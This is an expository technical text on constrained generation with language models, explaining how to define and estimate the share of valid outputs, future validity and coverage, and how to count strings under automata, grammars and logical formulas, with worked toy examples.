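# Estimating the share of valid outputs in constrained generation and measuring what a generative model covers

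## Deciding which share to estimate

In constrained generation, a generative model produces text, code or data under a formal rule that a program can check. The rule, or constraint, may be a regular expression for dates, a grammar for a programming language, a logical formula over the fields of a form, or a test program that accepts or rejects a finished answer. Each constraint sorts complete outputs into valid and invalid ones. Developers mostly want constraints so that other software can read the model's output. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, guarantees that every response fits a schema, a description of the fields a data record must have and the type of each.

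A valid output can still have the wrong content. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) had six commercial models fill in records in JSON, a common text format for structured data, from PDF documents. In one subject area, 90% of the outputs were valid, but the pass rate for their content was 12.5%. The share of valid outputs measures only how often outputs meet the constraint somebody chose to write down, so a high share doesn't support conclusions about anything the constraint leaves out.

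Even for a fixed constraint, the share of valid outputs can be defined in more than one way. It can count every possible output equally or weight each by the model's probability of producing it. It can also be measured partway through an output, over the possible completions. A different share is the fraction of valid outputs that the model has already generated. These shares can differ by orders of magnitude, so a careful estimate of the wrong one is of little use.

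### How masking enforces a constraint

A large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the tokens so far (the partial output, or prefix), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including a special token that ends the output. The probability of a whole output x with tokens x₁ to xₙ is the product of the step probabilities:

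p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The prompt stays fixed throughout, and the last factor belongs to the end token.

This product does not involve the constraint. Masking is the usual way to impose one, and *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the loop. Before drawing each token, the sampler passes the prefix to a completion engine, which checks, for each token in the vocabulary, whether the prefix extended by that token could still grow into a valid output. The engine returns a one for each token that could and a zero for each that could not. The sampler sets the probability of every token marked zero to zero, rescales the others to sum to one, and draws the next token from them. The loop then repeats with the longer prefix. The end token gets a one only when the prefix is already a valid output.

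As Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability*, a masked output that reaches the end token is always valid, because every step keeps the prefix completable and the end token is available only after a valid string. An output that the software cuts off at a maximum length before the end token may well be invalid, unless the engine also took the remaining length into account. Alpay and Senturk also show that the mask depends only on which strings are valid, so two grammars that describe the same strings produce the same mask at every step, although one may take far more computation.

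A one in the mask means that at least one valid completion follows that token. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that it does not show how much probability the model gives to those completions, so masked outputs do not in general appear in the proportions the model would give them.

### Counting the valid outputs

A constraint small enough to work through by hand helps distinguish the quantities. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one that later papers have reused. Outputs are strings of five bits, and a string is valid if it is 00000 or begins with 1. Each bit is one token and every output has exactly five, so the end token can be ignored.

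Sixteen strings begin with 1. Together with 00000 that makes 17 valid strings among 32. The count share is this ratio:

count share = (number of valid outputs) / (number of all outputs of the permitted lengths) = 17/32 ≈ 0.531

The count share is calculated without a model. It measures how restrictive the rule is, and it equals the success rate of a generator that picks among all permitted strings with equal probability. It depends on which lengths are permitted. If all strings of one to five bits counted as outputs and the same 17 were valid, the share would be 17/62, or 27%.

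The share also depends on what counts as one output. Language models assign probability to sequences of tokens, and many token sequences can spell the same string of characters, as Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*. Suppose the vocabulary had a third token, 00, beside 0 and 1. The string 00000 would then have eight spellings, the sixteen strings that begin with 1 would have 29 between them, and all 32 strings together would have 70. Counting token sequences gives a share of 37/70, close to the 17/32 from counting strings, but 00000 now accounts for 8 of 37 valid items instead of 1 of 17. Strings are usually the sensible thing to count, since a parser or a reader sees the string, and the probability of a string is then the sum over all its spellings. Non-standard spellings usually add little to that sum.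 *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) reports that models typically give each of them a small probability, but never zero, so an exact figure has to include them.

### Weighing them by the model's probabilities

A user of a model meets outputs as often as the model produces them, and that calls for a sum of probabilities. The valid mass is the total probability of valid outputs when the model generates without any constraint:

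valid mass = Z = Σ p(x), summed over all valid x

If a model emits 0 and 1 with equal probability at every step, each string has probability 1/32 and the valid mass is 17/32, the same as the count share. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this uniform case, which is convenient but hides the difference between counting strings and weighting them by probability.

Now take a model that emits 0 with probability 0.9 at every step, independently of what came before. The strings that begin with 1 have a total probability of 0.1, and the string 00000 has probability 0.9⁵ = 0.590. So the valid mass is 0.690, and the model breaks the rule in 31.0% of its outputs. The count share is still 17/32, because the rule and the set of strings have not changed.

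The valid mass depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. The most common setting is temperature. Values below 1 sharpen the step probabilities, and values above 1 flatten them. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a method for computing guaranteed bounds on the valid mass, uses the model's raw probabilities, which correspond to temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the skewed five-bit model would emit 0 with probability 81/82, and its valid mass would rise from 0.690 to 0.953. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret if the temperature isn't reported with it.

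In real tasks, the fraction of strings that are valid can be very different from the probability that a model produces a valid one. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on producing strings of sixteen balanced brackets, nested at most three deep. Of the 65,536 possible strings of sixteen opening or closing brackets, 610 meet this rule, just under 1%. The model's valid mass was only about 10⁻⁷, because most of what it writes without constraints is not a string of sixteen brackets. It would need about ten million unconstrained attempts, on average, to produce one valid string.

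Dividing by the valid mass turns the model's probabilities into a distribution over valid outputs alone, the conditional target:

q(x) = p(x) / Z for valid x, and 0 for every other x

This is the distribution most people mean when they ask for "the model's answer, but in the right format". It preserves the ratio of probabilities between any two valid outputs. Under the uniform model, each of the 17 strings gets 1/17. Under the skewed model, 00000 gets 0.590/0.690, or 85.5%, 10000 gets 9.5%, and the remaining fifteen share about 5%.

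### Looking ahead from a partial output

To draw from the conditional target token by token, one needs to know what each candidate token does to the chances of ending up valid. Future validity is the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from a given prefix s, finishes with a valid output:

Φ(s) = Σ p(z | s), summed over all completions z that make s followed by z valid

Nie and colleagues coined the term. Park and colleagues call the same quantity expected future grammaticality, and Alpay and Senturk call it survival probability.

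Under the uniform five-bit model, only one of the sixteen completions after a first 0 is valid, so Φ(0) = 1/16. Every completion after a first 1 is valid, so Φ(1) = 1. Averaging over the first bit gives the future validity at the empty prefix, ½ × 1/16 + ½ × 1 = 17/32, which equals the valid mass. The skewed model has the same valid completions but weights them differently, so Φ(0) = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, while Φ(1) is still 1.

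Both tokens can have a future validity below 1. In a three-bit example from *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), a string is valid if it contains exactly one 1. Under a uniform model, future validity is 1/2 after a first 0, because two of the four completions are valid, and 1/4 after a first 1, because only one is.

The conditional target chooses the next token y after prefix s with probability

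q(y | s) = p(y | s) × Φ(sy) / Φ(s)

where sy is the prefix extended by y. For the uniform five-bit model this gives a first 0 the probability (½ × 1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17. Masking allows both first bits and so starts with 0 half the time. Only the ratios between the future validities matter here. If an estimator returns twice the true value for every candidate token, the sampling probabilities come out right anyway.

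Future validity is easily confused with feasible mass, which *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) defines as the total probability that the model gives, at one step, to the tokens the mask allows. Any masking program can record feasible mass without extra computation. In the skewed example, the feasible mass at the first step is 1 because both bits are allowed, but the future validity is only 0.690. After a first 0, the feasible mass is 0.9 and the future validity is 0.656. Future validity depends on the whole rest of the output rather than just the next token, so computing it exactly means summing over a number of completions that grows exponentially with length. For real models and constraints, people nearly always have to approximate it.

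### Measuring what has already turned up

Count share, valid mass and future validity describe the constraint and the model before anyone has drawn a single output. Coverage describes a particular collection of outputs, such as the results of a test campaign. Ecologists have the same problem when they survey a forest and want to know how complete their list of species is. Chao, Kubota and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying sample completeness and comparing diversities among assemblages*, put two notions of completeness into one formula. Read "species" as a distinct valid output, or as a category of outputs, with probability pᵢ:

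C(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q over the species seen) / (Σ pᵢ^q over all species)

Setting q = 0 turns every term into 1 and gives the count coverage, the number of species seen divided by the number that exist. Setting q = 1 makes the denominator 1 and gives the mass coverage, the probability that a fresh draw belongs to a species already seen. (Here q is an exponent, unrelated to the conditional target.) One minus the mass coverage is the missing mass, which *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) defines as the total probability of the unseen symbols. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the missing mass to samplers built on language models, as the probability that the next draw is new.

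Count coverage and mass coverage can differ widely. Suppose a campaign on the skewed five-bit model, drawing from the conditional target, has produced only 00000. Its count coverage is 1/17, or 5.9%, but its mass coverage is 85.5%. A tester who tried all sixteen strings that begin with 1, but not 00000, would have a count coverage of 94.1% and a mass coverage of 14.5%. The first campaign covers most of what ordinary users will see. The second is more useful if one rare string crashes the receiving program, or if an adversary can steer the model towards rare outputs.

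Reporting mass coverage also requires naming the sampler. If only 00000 has been seen, the next draw repeats it with probability 0.855 under the conditional target, 0.9 under masking and 0.590 when the model runs without constraint. The choice of categories matters just as much. If the valid strings are grouped by their first bit, two tests, 00000 and 10000, achieve full coverage of both kinds. Grouping by wording has the opposite problem, because paraphrases count as separate items. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* notes that this inflates the estimate of what is still unseen.

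### Matching the quantity to the task

Deployment decisions often depend on a threshold. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe for a given model if the valid mass is at or above a chosen threshold, and risky otherwise. With a threshold of 0.6, the uniform five-bit model fails at 0.531 and the skewed one passes at 0.690. The count share is 17/32 for both models, so it can't distinguish them. But the valid mass wouldn't help choose the first bit, because it is a single number for the whole output and sampling needs a value for each candidate token.

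The table gives the quantity needed for each task and its value for the skewed model. The coverage figures are for the case where 00000 is the only output seen and draws come from the conditional target.

| Task | Quantity | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge how restrictive a rule is | Count share | 17/32 |
| Certify how often the unconstrained model breaks the rule | Valid mass | 0.690, a failure rate of 31.0% |
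| Draw valid outputs in the model's own proportions | Future validity of each candidate token | 0.656 after a first 0, 1 after a first 1 |
| Report how many of the distinct valid cases a test has tried | Count coverage | 5.9% |
| Report how likely the next draw is to be something new | Missing mass (one minus mass coverage) | 14.5% |

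## Counting completions under a regular expression or a grammar

If a model gives every token the same probability, the future validity of a prefix is the number of its valid completions divided by the number of all its completions. The denominator is a power of the vocabulary size. At realistic output lengths, there are too many completions to list one at a time, but for many common constraints a short program can count the valid ones exactly in a fraction of a second. When the program fails, it is usually because it counts some outputs more than once.

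### Counting backward through an automaton

Software can turn any regular expression into a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts it if the machine stops in a final state. The automaton is deterministic if each symbol leads from a state to at most one next state. Each accepted string then follows exactly one path from the start state to a final state, so we can count the strings by counting these paths.

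A string is valid under the five-bit rule if it is 00000 or begins with 1. The rule needs three states. From Start, a 0 leads to Zeros and a 1 leads to Free. Zeros allows only another 0, which leads back to Zeros. Free allows either bit, and both lead back to Free. Zeros and Free are final.

To count strings of length n, one unrolls the automaton: each state gets a copy for each position from 0 to n, and transitions run only from one layer to the next. In the last layer, final states receive the value 1 and all others 0. Working backward, each state then receives the sum of the values its symbols lead to. With N(q, r) for the number of ways to finish from state q using exactly r more symbols, the rule is:

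N(q, 0) = 1 if q is final, and 0 otherwise

N(q, r) = Σ N(q′, r − 1), summed over all symbols, where q′ is the state the symbol leads to

A symbol that leads nowhere adds nothing. For the five-bit rule this gives:

| Symbols left | Start | Zeros | Free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 17 | 1 | 32 |

To count the completions of a prefix, we run it through the automaton and look up the count for the state it reaches and the number of symbols left. With four symbols left, the prefix 0 reaches Zeros and has 1 completion, while the prefix 1 reaches Free and has 16. Dividing these counts by the 16 possible endings gives the same future validities as before, 1/16 and 1.

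Counting takes one addition per transition per layer. The bracket rule that Nie and colleagues used in their test (sixteen brackets, nested at most three deep) needs four states, one for each depth from 0 to 3. Sixteen rounds of additions over those states give the count of 610 valid strings without generating any of them.

If outputs may have any length up to n, the count for each final state gets an extra 1 in every layer, for the option of stopping there. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) gets the same result by padding shorter outputs with a dummy symbol until all have length n.

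The table also yields a sampler. At state q with r symbols left, the sampler chooses the symbol leading to q′ with probability N(q′, r − 1) / N(q, r). When these fractions are multiplied along a whole string, each numerator cancels the next denominator, so every valid string has probability 1/N(Start, n). *On the Complexity of Language Membership for Probabilistic Words* (2025) points out that prefix counts also support enumeration and ranking. To find the tenth valid string in numerical order, one skips the single string that begins with 0 and looks for the ninth among the 16 that begin with 1. Finding strings by position lets a tester split a large set of valid inputs among several machines without storing the set.

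### Grammars with one parse per string

Program code and JSON allow unlimited nesting, which a context-free grammar can describe but a finite automaton cannot. A context-free grammar is a set of rules, each of which replaces a placeholder, called a nonterminal, with a sequence of nonterminals and ordinary symbols. Every string is generated from the same nonterminal, called the start symbol. A parse tree records which rules produced which parts of a string. A grammar is unambiguous if every string it generates has exactly one parse tree.

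Counting is simplest when every rule has the form A → BC or A → a, known as Chomsky normal form. Any context-free grammar has an equivalent in this form, apart from the treatment of the empty string. Let N(A, i) be the number of strings of length i that A can generate. Then N(A, 1) is the number of rules A → a, and for longer strings:

N(A, i) = Σ N(B, k) × N(C, i − k), summed over all rules A → BC and all k from 1 to i − 1

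The program tries every rule and every place to divide the string in two. In an unambiguous grammar, no string comes from two different choices, so the sum counts each string once. *A Unifying Perspective on Succinct Data Representations* (2023) describes this as a simple dynamic programming approach that takes polynomial time.

Counting the completions of a prefix requires tracking the position of each stretch of the string as well as its length. The program keeps a separate count for each stretch and, at positions the prefix has filled, allows only the prefix's symbol. *Sampling Markov Models under Constraints* (Rivaud and Pachet, 2018) organises the calculation this way and also weights the strings by a Markov model, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding symbols. The method takes time of order n³g³, where n is the length of the string and g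 is the size of the grammar.

For example, balanced brackets have an unambiguous grammar with the rules S → ( S ) S and S → nothing. Let B(m) be the number of balanced strings with m pairs. If the first pair encloses k pairs, the other m − 1 − k are to its right, so B(m) = Σ B(k) × B(m − 1 − k), summed over k from 0 to m − 1. Starting from B(0) = 1, this gives B(1) = 1, B(2) = 2 and B(3) = 1×2 + 1×1 + 2×1 = 5. Three of these five strings begin with "((" and two with "()".

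A uniform sampler must therefore choose the second bracket with probabilities 3/5 and 2/5. A sampler that makes a fair choice between the valid tokens at each step, as masking does with a uniform model, gives each bracket 1/2. The results differ:

| String | Choice in proportion to completions | Fair choice between valid tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ((())) | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| (()()) | 1/5 | 1/8 |
| (())() | 1/5 | 1/8 |
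|(()) | 1/5 | 1/4 |
|()() | 1/5 | 1/4 |

The fair choice gives a lower probability to strings that require more open decisions. The strings (()()) and (())() each require three, and the others require two.

Uniform sampling is useful for generating varied test inputs for a parser when there is no reason to prefer any of them. It doesn't reproduce the relative probabilities a language model assigns to valid outputs.

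### Runs and parses that outnumber strings

The backward count adds up paths. A nondeterministic automaton may have several transitions from the same state for the same symbol, and it accepts a string if at least one path for that string ends in a final state. If a string has two such paths, called accepting runs, the program counts it twice.

Sun and Meel give an example in which the names Alice and Bob must occur two positions apart. Their automaton treats all other words as a single third symbol and has a separate run for each place where the pair could begin. The sequence Alice Bob Bob Alice has two runs, because one pair begins at the first word and another at the second. Over these three symbols, the automaton has 36 accepting runs of length four, but only 32 sequences are valid. Counting runs therefore overstates the number of valid sequences by one eighth, an error that could easily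 go unnoticed.

Larger errors can be easy to detect because the count exceeds the number of possible strings. For example, suppose a bit string is valid if it contains a 1, and an automaton has one accepting run for each 1 in the string. At length three it has 12 accepting runs, although only eight strings exist and seven are valid. At length twenty, it has about ten times as many accepting runs as there are valid strings.

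Ambiguous grammars have the same problem with parse trees. The rules S → (), S → ( S ) and S → S S also generate the balanced strings, except the empty one. But ()()() has two parses, because the rule S → S S can split it after the first pair or after the second. The program returns 6 for three pairs instead of 5, and a sampler built on its counts draws ()()() a third of the time. At ten pairs, it returns 206,098 for a set of 16,796 strings. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) notes that the number of parse trees of a single ambiguous string can grow like the Catalan numbers, which is roughly fourfold with each added symbol. Under the rules S → S S and S → a, the single string of twenty a's has 1,767,263,190 parses.

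The standard solution for automata is to make them deterministic. Each state of the new automaton represents the set of old states that a string could have reached so far, so m old states can produce up to 2^m new ones. Sun and Meel note that a regular expression with k symbols always has a nondeterministic automaton with k + 1 states, while a deterministic one may need exponentially many. In a classic example, a nondeterministic automaton can check that the twentieth bit from the end is 1 with 21 states, while the smallest deterministic one has 1,048,576.

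Counting these strings doesn't require the large automaton. Only one bit is the twentieth from the end, so each valid string has exactly one accepting run in the 21-state automaton. This makes the automaton unambiguous, so the backward count on its states is already correct. Arenas, Croquevielle, Jayaram and Riveros, in *#NFA admits an FPRAS* (2019), prove that exact counting and uniform sampling take polynomial time for every unambiguous automaton. A program can test for ambiguity by running two copies of the automaton side by side and checking whether they can accept the same string along different paths.

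No test can determine for every context-free grammar whether it is ambiguous. In practice, if a parser generator turns a grammar into a deterministic parser without reporting a conflict, the grammar is unambiguous. Listing all valid strings at a few short lengths and comparing their number with the program's count also helps. Rivaud and Pachet describe an exact method that also works for some ambiguous grammars, if no two nonterminals generate the same string.

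If the ambiguity is mild, sampling can correct for it. One uses the counts to draw parses uniformly, then finds how many parses each drawn string has. The average of 1/(number of parses), multiplied by the total number of parses, estimates the number of strings. For three bracket pairs, four of the six parses belong to strings with one parse each, and the other two belong to the same string. The average over all six parses is (4 × 1 + 2 × ½)/6 = 5/6, which gives 5/6 × 6 = 5 strings. *Marginal Inference queries in Hidden Markov Models under context-free grammar constraints* (2022) proves guarantees for an accept-or-reject version of this method for a restricted class of grammars.

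The corrected estimate can be badly wrong when a grammar is severely ambiguous. Suppose a grammar generates the string of twenty a's with 1.77 billion parses, plus a million other strings with one parse each. Fewer than one draw in 1,700 produces any of the million. A sample of 1,000 draws contains none of them 57% of the time, and the estimate is then 1 instead of 1,000,001, with no scatter in the sample to indicate the error.

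### Tokens, characters and grammar symbols

People write constraints over characters, but a language model emits tokens. Decoding tools handle this by expanding each token into its characters, as Li, Dong and colleagues explain in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026). For an automaton, the tool follows each token's characters from each state and, if the path exists, adds a transition labelled with the token from the first state on the path to the last.

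The backward count on this new automaton counts token sequences. With the tokens 0, 1 and 00 from the earlier example, it returns 37 for the five-bit rule instead of 17. A sampler that uses these counts starts with 1 with probability 29/37, 0 with probability 5/37 and 00 with probability 3/37. It draws 00000, which has eight tokenisations, more than three times as often as a uniform sampler over strings would. Determinism doesn't help here, because it only ensures that each token sequence is counted once, and a string can have several token sequences.

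To get the count share, a list of distinct test cases or a uniform draw of strings, one should count strings with the character automaton and tokenise afterwards. A program that must work in tokens can instead allow only one standard tokenisation of each string. In the example, always taking the longest possible token means forbidding the tokens 0 and 00 directly after the token 0. Enforcing this takes one extra bit of memory in the automaton and reduces the count from 37 to 17.

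To compute a real model's valid mass or future validity, sum over all token sequences that produce a valid string, since each carries part of that string's probability. An ambiguous automaton can still make the total too high, because two runs of the same token sequence would count its probability twice.

A length limit in tokens also describes a different set from a limit in characters, because five tokens from the small vocabulary can spell anything from five to ten characters. Programming-language grammars add another alphabet. Li and colleagues describe the usual two stages, in which a lexer groups characters into terminals, such as a number or a variable name, and a parser processes only the terminals. A count of terminal sequences therefore treats all variable names as one item, which represents 217,180,147,158 strings if names have one to eight lower-case letters.

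Counts this large can also exceed the range of standard double-precision numbers, which stop near 10³⁰⁸. Li and colleagues give the vocabulary of the Llama-3 models as 128,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁵¹¹ sequences of 100 tokens. A counting program therefore has to use exact integers of unlimited size or store logarithms.

### Why exact counting is hard

For some constraints, every automaton of manageable size is ambiguous. Exact counting for these constraints is among the hardest problems in #P, the class of problems that count solutions a program can check quickly. A polynomial-time method for any of these hardest problems would give one for every problem in #P, and nobody has found one or expects to.

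Rivaud and Pachet show the hardness with a short construction. They start from a logical formula, such as (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃), in which each clause requires at least one of two conditions to hold. Counting the assignments of true and false that satisfy such formulas is one of the hard problems in #P. For each clause, they build a branch of an automaton that reads the values of all n variables in order, with 1 for true. The branch accepts only the values that make the clause false for the clause's two variables, and either value for the others. The whole automaton therefore accepts exactly the assignments that break at least one clause, and subtracting their number from 2ⁿ gives the number that satisfy the formula.

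In the example, the branch for the first clause accepts 000 and 001, and the other branch accepts 000 and 100. There are four runs but only three distinct strings, because both branches accept 000, so 8 − 3 = 5 assignments satisfy the formula. Each branch is trivial to count alone, so all the difficulty comes from the overlaps, which become unmanageable with hundreds of clauses.

Checking whether an automaton accepts any string of length n is easy, because one accepting path is enough. Masking therefore takes little computation even when the completions are too hard to count, since it depends only on whether their number is zero. But computing future validity is as hard as counting. Nie and colleagues prove this for context-free grammars, using a model that picks symbols uniformly. If a program could compute the future validity of each possible first symbol, the sum of those values times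 a known power of the alphabet size would be the number of strings of length n that the grammar generates.

### Estimating the count from layered samples

The count can be approximated efficiently. A fully polynomial-time randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS) takes a relative error ε and a failure probability δ, and returns a number within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Kannan, Sweedyk and Mahaney found a slightly slower than polynomial method for automata in 1995, and Arenas and his colleagues later found the first FPRAS.

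Meel and de Colnet (2025), in *Towards practical FPRAS for #NFA*, give the fastest of the three schemes they compare. It works forward through the unrolled automaton. For each state in each layer, it estimates how many strings reach that state and keeps random samples of them:

1. The start state has one string, the empty one, and the sample contains it.
2. For each later state, the program takes the samples of all its predecessors. It thins them at random until every string has the same probability ρ of being present.
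3. It extends each remaining string by the symbol on the transition.
4. It removes duplicates. The predecessors have a fixed order, and a string that comes through one of them stays only if no earlier predecessor with the same symbol could also have produced it.
5. The number of strings left, divided by ρ, estimates how many strings reach the state. To steady the estimate, the program keeps many sample sets, averages the results in batches and takes the median of the averages.
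6. It thins the samples again, so that each set holds about one string on average, and goes on to the next state.

The estimate at the final state is the answer. The program repeats the whole procedure several times and takes the median again.

The duplicate rule excludes a string if an earlier predecessor could have produced it, whether or not that predecessor's sample contains it. Suppose that 000 and 001 reach the first predecessor, that 000 and 100 reach the second, and that ρ is ½. The first predecessor contributes one string on average. The second contributes half a string, because only 100 is eligible. Dividing the total of 1.5 by ½ gives 3, the correct number of distinct strings. If the program removed only the duplicates it found in its samples, 000 would have two chances to enter, and the estimate would average 3.5.

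Arenas and his colleagues build each new sample from scratch, one symbol at a time, because samples extended from the same earlier sample are not independent. This requires estimating the size of two overlapping unions of sets at every symbol. Meel and de Colnet instead extend old samples and bound the resulting dependence. Two strings are likely to appear together if their paths coincide up to some late state. But the more strings reach that state, the smaller the fraction of pairs whose paths diverge exactly there, and these two effects offset each other enough to control the variance.

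The saving is very large. The table includes an intermediate scheme by Meel, Chakraborty and Mathur, and it omits constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the length and m is the number of states.

| Scheme | Running time | With n = m = 100 and a 10% error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arenas and colleagues | n¹⁷m¹⁷/ε¹⁴ | 10⁸² steps |
| Meel, Chakraborty and Mathur | (n¹⁰m² + n⁶m³)/ε⁴ | 10²⁸ steps |
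| Meel and de Colnet | n²m³/ε² | 10¹² steps |

A trillion steps is feasible, but the constant factors are large. With its settings, Meel and de Colnet's algorithm needs about 6.1 million sample sets for each of some 10,000 states in the same example, and 24 repetitions for a failure probability of 5%. They write that a practical implementation still needs better data structures and engineering.

Steering generation requires counting the completions of a prefix, so the scheme has to run backward from the final state. Sun and Meel do this in NFA-LM, where they also weight the completions by a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the language model. A prefix may reach several states with overlapping completions, and their program removes the duplicates in the same way when it looks up the prefix.

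Approximate counts give only approximately uniform samples, and the errors compound with each symbol. If every count is within 1%, the probability of a single choice can be off by about 2%. Over 100 symbols, the probability of a whole string can be off by a factor of seven in the worst case. Keeping that factor close to 1 for strings of length n requires a relative error ε well below 1/n in each count, which takes a lot of computation because the running time has ε² in its denominator.

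### Ambiguous grammars

For context-free grammars, the best method for decades was that of Gore and colleagues (1997), which also took slightly longer than polynomial time. Meel and de Colnet (2024) gave a polynomial-time scheme in *#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS*. The final version, presented at the SODA conference in 2026, corrects minor errors in two of the algorithms and their proofs. *On the Complexity of Language Membership for Probabilistic Words*, written before the conference, describes the result as recently claimed.

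The scheme follows the exact method for unambiguous grammars but uses samples in place of its exact counts. For each nonterminal and length, the program builds a set of strings from smaller sets by concatenation and union. Where a rule joins two parts, the program combines every sampled left part with every sampled right part and thins the result. Where several rules or splits lead to the same nonterminal, it keeps a string only from the first source that could have produced it. It lists sets in full when they are small enough, so the answer for a toy grammar is exact. For a range of lengths, *From Alternation to FPRAS* (2025) adds up the estimates for each length, and the total keeps the same kind of guarantee.

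Meel and de Colnet prove a running time of order n¹⁵P¹⁴/ε⁴, where P is the size of the table of sets. For a grammar with g rules, their construction gives a table of order gn³, with a set for each rule, length and split, copied for each position in the string. Substituting gn³ for P gives g¹⁴n⁵⁷/ε⁴. For ten rules and strings of ten symbols, the bound is 10⁷¹ steps before the constants and the error term. This is a worst-case bound, and a better analysis might lower it a great deal, as happened with automata. The theorem shows that ambiguity doesn't force an exponential running time, but it doesn't provide a practical program for realistic grammars.

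It is usually better to rewrite the grammar so that each string has one parse, because the exact count then takes a fraction of a second. If that is too difficult, limiting the nesting depth turns the grammar into a finite automaton with one state for each possible sequence of open brackets. With a depth limit of ten, one kind of bracket needs only 11 states and three kinds need 88,573. The exact backward count handles 88,573 states easily, but the m³ in the approximation scheme for automata would already make that scheme impractical.

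## Counting weighted solutions of a logical constraint

Some constraints restrict which values may occur together rather than the order of symbols. One option in a configuration may rule out another, an action in a plan may require an earlier one, and one field in a record may make another compulsory. A logical formula over the fields expresses such rules directly, while a grammar may have to list the permitted combinations.

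### Solutions and their weights

Suppose a generator fills in account records. Every business account needs a tax number, and every private account needs a date of birth. Let a mean that the account is a business account, b that the record contains a date of birth, and c that it contains a tax number. The rule is then:

(a or b) and (not a or c)

Each bracket is a clause, and each variable or negated variable in it is a literal. An assignment makes every variable true or false, and it is a solution if every clause contains at least one true literal. Model counting means finding the number of solutions. (Logicians call a solution a model, which has nothing to do with language models.)

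For weighted model counting, Fichte and Hecher (2024), in *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023*, give each literal a weight between 0 and 1. The weight of a solution is the product of the weights of its literals, and the weighted count is the sum over all solutions. Suppose that a is true with probability 0.6, b with probability 0.5 and c with probability 0.2, all independently:

| Business account (a) | Date of birth (b) | Tax number (c) | Weight |
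| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | yes | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| no | yes | no | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

Four of the 8 assignments are solutions, so the count share is 0.5. The weighted count is 0.32, which is this generator's valid mass.

If a is true, 2 of the 4 completions are valid, with a total weight of 0.2, because c must be true and b can take either value. If a is false, 2 of the 4 are also valid, but their total weight is 0.5. Under the conditional target, a is therefore true with probability 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.32 = 0.375. Under masking, that probability would be 0.6, because both values of a can still lead to a valid record.

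A field with several options needs one variable per option, plus clauses that make exactly one of those variables true. For a size field with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each variable has a weight equal to its option's probability when true and a weight of 1 when false. The product of the weights for each permitted choice is then the probability of that choice.

Translating a rule into clauses often adds helper variables that are not part of the record. Projected counting treats solutions that differ only in the helpers as one. If the variable *a* in the example were a helper, there would be three solutions instead of four, because the two with both a date of birth and a tax number differ only in *a*. A plain count would be too high by a third, the same kind of error that ambiguous automata cause.

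### Branching, splitting and caching

An exact counter picks a variable, counts the solutions under each of its two values and adds the two counts. In *Constrained Counting and Sampling*, Meel (2017) traces this approach to the search procedures of SAT solvers, programs that look for a single solution of a formula. A counter doesn't have to visit every solution, because once a partial assignment satisfies all the clauses, each remaining variable is free to take either value and doubles the count. In the example, setting a to true leaves only the clause (c). Setting c to true satisfies it and leaves b free, which gives 2 solutions. Setting a to false leaves only (b), which gives 2 more.

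If the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, the counter counts each group separately and multiplies the results. Ten unrelated accounts have 30 variables and about a billion assignments. The counter does only ten small counts, and their product is 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 solutions with a total weight of 0.32¹⁰, or about 0.000011.

Caching saves work when different branches leave the same clauses to satisfy. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and at least one of any two consecutive steps must include a safety check. There are 32,951,280,099 valid plans. Once a step includes a check, the earlier choices no longer affect the rest, so a counter that goes through the steps in order produces fewer than 100 different remaining formulas. It counts the solutions of each formula once and then reuses the result.

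These techniques depend on the structure of the formula, and some formulas have no useful structure. Jain, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe the worst case in *Solving Restricted Versions of #SAT Faster than 2^m*. Under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about satisfiability, no method can count the solutions of every formula with n variables and m clauses in time proportional to (2 − ε)ⁿ or (2 − ε)^m, for any fixed ε above zero. Their algorithm is faster when clauses have at most k literals, reducing the exponent from m to m(1 − 1/(5k)). For 100 clauses of three literals, it takes about 2⁹³ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰, ignoring polynomial factors.

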